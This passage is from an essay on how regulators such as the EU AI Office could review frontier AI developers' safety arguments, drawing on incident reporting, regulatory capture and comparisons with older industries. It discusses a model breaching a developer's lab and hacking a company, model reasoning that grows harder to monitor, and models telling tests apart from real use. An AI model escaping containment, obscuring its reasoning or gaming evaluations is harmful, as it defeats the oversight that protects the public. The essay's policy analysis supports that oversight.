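A review that begins when a company wants to sell a model can come too late for this danger, because the model may already have caused harm in the developer's own laboratory. The Model Report is about release, so the developer would need a separate argument before the test, showing that the model could not get out or could do little damage if it did. Similarly, the FDA sees the plan for a drug trial in advance and can stop the trial.

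It is less clear how the AI Act applies. According to Uuk's summary, the New York Times considered the breach a murky case because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required OpenAI to report the breach, but that this duty may not cover future incidents. OpenAI told the AI Office about the breach, so the gap in the law did not keep this incident secret. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating both companies.

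California's law pays more attention to models that companies use internally, but it counts losing control of a model as a critical safety incident only if this causes death or bodily injury. An incident in which a model hacked a company but hurt nobody might not qualify under that heading.

Even under a perfect reporting rule, regulators would learn of a breach only after it had happened. Developers who sign the EU's Code promise some checks during development, and the AI Office could use these to ask, before the most dangerous tests begin, how the developer will contain the model. The developer could make one containment argument for each type of test environment, rather than for every experiment, and revise it when a new model is much better at hacking than the last.

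### Have the laws changed the documents?

The public evidence that these laws have improved safety arguments is thin and indirect. In July 2026, OpenAI published an account of how its safety, security and transparency work matches the EU's Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). It did so just before enforcement began, which suggests that the Code influenced what OpenAI chose to explain. But a company can match its practices to requirements without improving them, and OpenAI was describing its own compliance.

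The Future of Life Institute noticed fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. This is likewise evidence of more material, but not necessarily of better reasoning.

Researchers could test for some improvements now by grading the newest frameworks against the criteria in SaferAI's 2025 study, in which most companies scored badly on governance. The Code requires signatories to assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking risk, and to describe this in their frameworks, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). Signatories' governance scores should therefore have risen. If their risk analysis scores had not risen as well, the law would have changed how companies assign responsibility for risk more than it changed their safety arguments.

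Another test is whether regulation changes how companies explain dropping safety promises. xAI and Google DeepMind both deleted promises in 2025. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change to their safety frameworks. Anthropic published a long explanation for dropping its pause commitment in February 2026, though it might have done so without the law. Comparing changes by all the large developers before and after the law took effect would give a better answer.

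The AI Office is best placed to measure correction, because it will have both versions of any Model Report it asks a developer to revise. It could have independent graders compare the two versions blind, then publish the results without the confidential details.

### How an AI regulator could become lenient

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 experts on American AI policy about how industry might capture regulation. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no rules, weak rules, or rules that stressed some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen described companies influencing which issues policymakers discuss, and 13 described lobbying and other advocacy. Ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control over the information policymakers receive.

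These figures measure how often experts raised a concern, not how often capture happens, and the interviews took place before the AI Office had its powers. Still, control over information matters most for reviewing safety arguments, because developers know far more than anyone else about their models.

AI developers write many of the standards that regulators hold them to. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers are expected to justify their criteria for acceptable risk, but they have room to decide what counts as an adequate justification, according to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026). American states check whether a company follows a framework that it wrote itself, so a company that sets a demanding rule has more chances to break the law than one that sets a loose rule. Regulators can reduce this problem by asking every company to meet a common minimum,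 such as stating how likely a catastrophe would have to be before it withheld a model.

The AI Office could also become too dependent on the companies' experts. Christoph notes that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models. Those who are may have worked for a developer or hope to. Hiring them gives the regulator people who know where the weak points are, so banning such hires would probably do more harm than good. The office could instead keep staff from reviewing a former employer and make them wait before joining a company they have reviewed. It also has to compete with other governments for staff. At least two of its employees left for the UK's AI Security Institute in one year, according to Transformer.

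Some leniency may come from the reward for signing the Code. In its guidelines, the Commission promises signatories more trust and says other companies can expect more requests for information. This encourages companies to sign, but signing is not evidence that a company reasons well. It would be better to give lighter treatment to companies whose earlier arguments have survived scrutiny, as the NRC's advisers did with NuScale's second design.

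Competition between countries also puts political pressure on regulators. The New York Times reported that fears about competitiveness had slowed the AI Act, and that the Commission had not decided whether to regulate more strictly if other countries would not follow. Soares reports that when the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of serious consequences. Officials could respond to such threats by asking fewer questions, even if they understand the models well and no company has influenced them.

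Common rules would ease this pressure. In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). But the United States, where most leading developers are based, opposes international regulation.

If the AI Office is lenient, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether developers have outmatched it or captured it. How it handles METR's published objections to Anthropic's arguments would be a good clue, but outsiders can't see that while its dialogues with developers stay private.

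### Making developers show their choices

Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points where developers have to make safety judgements. Developers would state what they decided at each point and why. The office could compare their answers and challenge the unusual ones, but it would not tell them what to decide.

In one of Martino Lena's examples, OpenAI counted GPT-6 Astra's refusals to answer dangerous questions as successes, assuming the model could have answered. Suppose human experts score 70 per cent on a test, and a model answers 55 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and refuses 35. OpenAI's method would give the model 90 per cent.

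| How the tester treats refusals | Model's score | Compared with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Counts them as failures | 55% | Below |
| Leaves them out | 85% | Above |
| Counts them as successes | 90% | Above |

The same answers can make the model look safe or dangerous. OpenAI's choice was cautious, but readers need to know about it before comparing the score with another company's.

In another of Martino Lena's examples, OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but released the model anyway and treated its underlying alignment as the main safeguard. This resembles the problem with the UK EPR's control systems, because monitoring and alignment are not fully independent safeguards. Reading a model's reasoning is one way to check whether it is aligned, so when monitoring gets worse, the evidence for alignment also gets weaker.

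Developers could treat a list of choices as a checklist and write a reassuring paragraph for each item. That would be harder if they also had to report how their conclusion would change under the main alternative to each choice. In the example above, a company that counted refusals as failures would have to disclose that the model beat the experts under both of the other methods. A regulator can require this disclosure without deciding which method is right.

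### Does the comparison with other industries hold?

The most basic objection is that regulators of older technologies knew what they were regulating. IGCC's *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum* argues that nuclear power and aerospace had recognisable endpoints, whereas AI's direction depends on choices that nobody has made yet. This is a serious problem for a government planning for AI's long-term effects, but less so for a reviewer of one safety argument, who has to judge a particular model over a limited period. If nobody can predict what better tools will enable that model to do within a year, the developer's claim should cover a shorter period.

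AI risk is also much harder to measure. Reactor engineers can calculate how a wall responds to an earthquake, and drug companies can count deaths. AI developers must estimate the chance of events that have never happened, using tests that a model may be able to distinguish from real use. If a regulator demanded a precise probability, developers might invent one. Martino Lena calls it overly optimistic to expect regulators to set fixed safety standards while the technology changes this fast.

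A reviewer can find faults in a safety argument without being able to measure the risk. METR found flaws in Anthropic's survey without knowing the probability of a catastrophe. The weaker the measurements, the more a safety argument depends on assumptions, and the more useful it is to have someone question them. If nobody can provide good enough evidence, the reviewer should say so. Whether to allow the model anyway then depends on how much uncertainty is acceptable, and the developer should not present approval as a finding that the model is safe.

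Speed is a harder problem. NuScale's first review took more than three years, while Anthropic's policy commits it to a new risk report every three to six months. If the AI Office copied the NRC's procedure, it would still be reviewing a model long after the developer had replaced it. Delay also does harm if the newer model has better safeguards, or if people have to go without useful products.

The office could spend most of its time on what successive models share, such as the developer's methods for testing, monitoring and containment, and review each new model mainly for what had changed. NuScale's much lighter second review supports this approach, but its second reactor resembled its first, whereas a new AI model may have abilities that make an old test useless. Boeing's assessment of MCAS shows the risk of reviewing only the changes when nobody checks how they work together. A shorter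 review therefore needs a rule for reopening old assumptions, for example whenever a model scores near the top of a test the developer relies on.

Regulators also need access early enough to use it. The EU had to wait months for access to Anthropic's most powerful model (Euronews, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later*, 2026). Anthropic also released Mythos 5.1 without first giving the UK's AI Security Institute access, Martino Lena reports, although its chief executive committed a few days later to having outside evaluators on site. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the laboratories. These teams could ask questions while the developer was still choosing its tests, but they might also start to see problems from the company's point of view. Rotating the staff and having people outside the laboratory check their work would reduce that danger.

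Finally, a standard format could preserve bad methods. BP used an official method that produced a useless estimate of how much spilled oil it could recover. If the AI Office required one set of tests for dangerous abilities, developers might keep using them after models had learned to recognise them or had reached the maximum score. The Code's flexible wording avoids this but makes weak arguments harder to reject. The office could standardise the questions and let developers choose their methods. Every developer would have to show that its tests could have detected the danger, for instance by running them on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to have the dangerous ability, and would have to replace any test that missed it.
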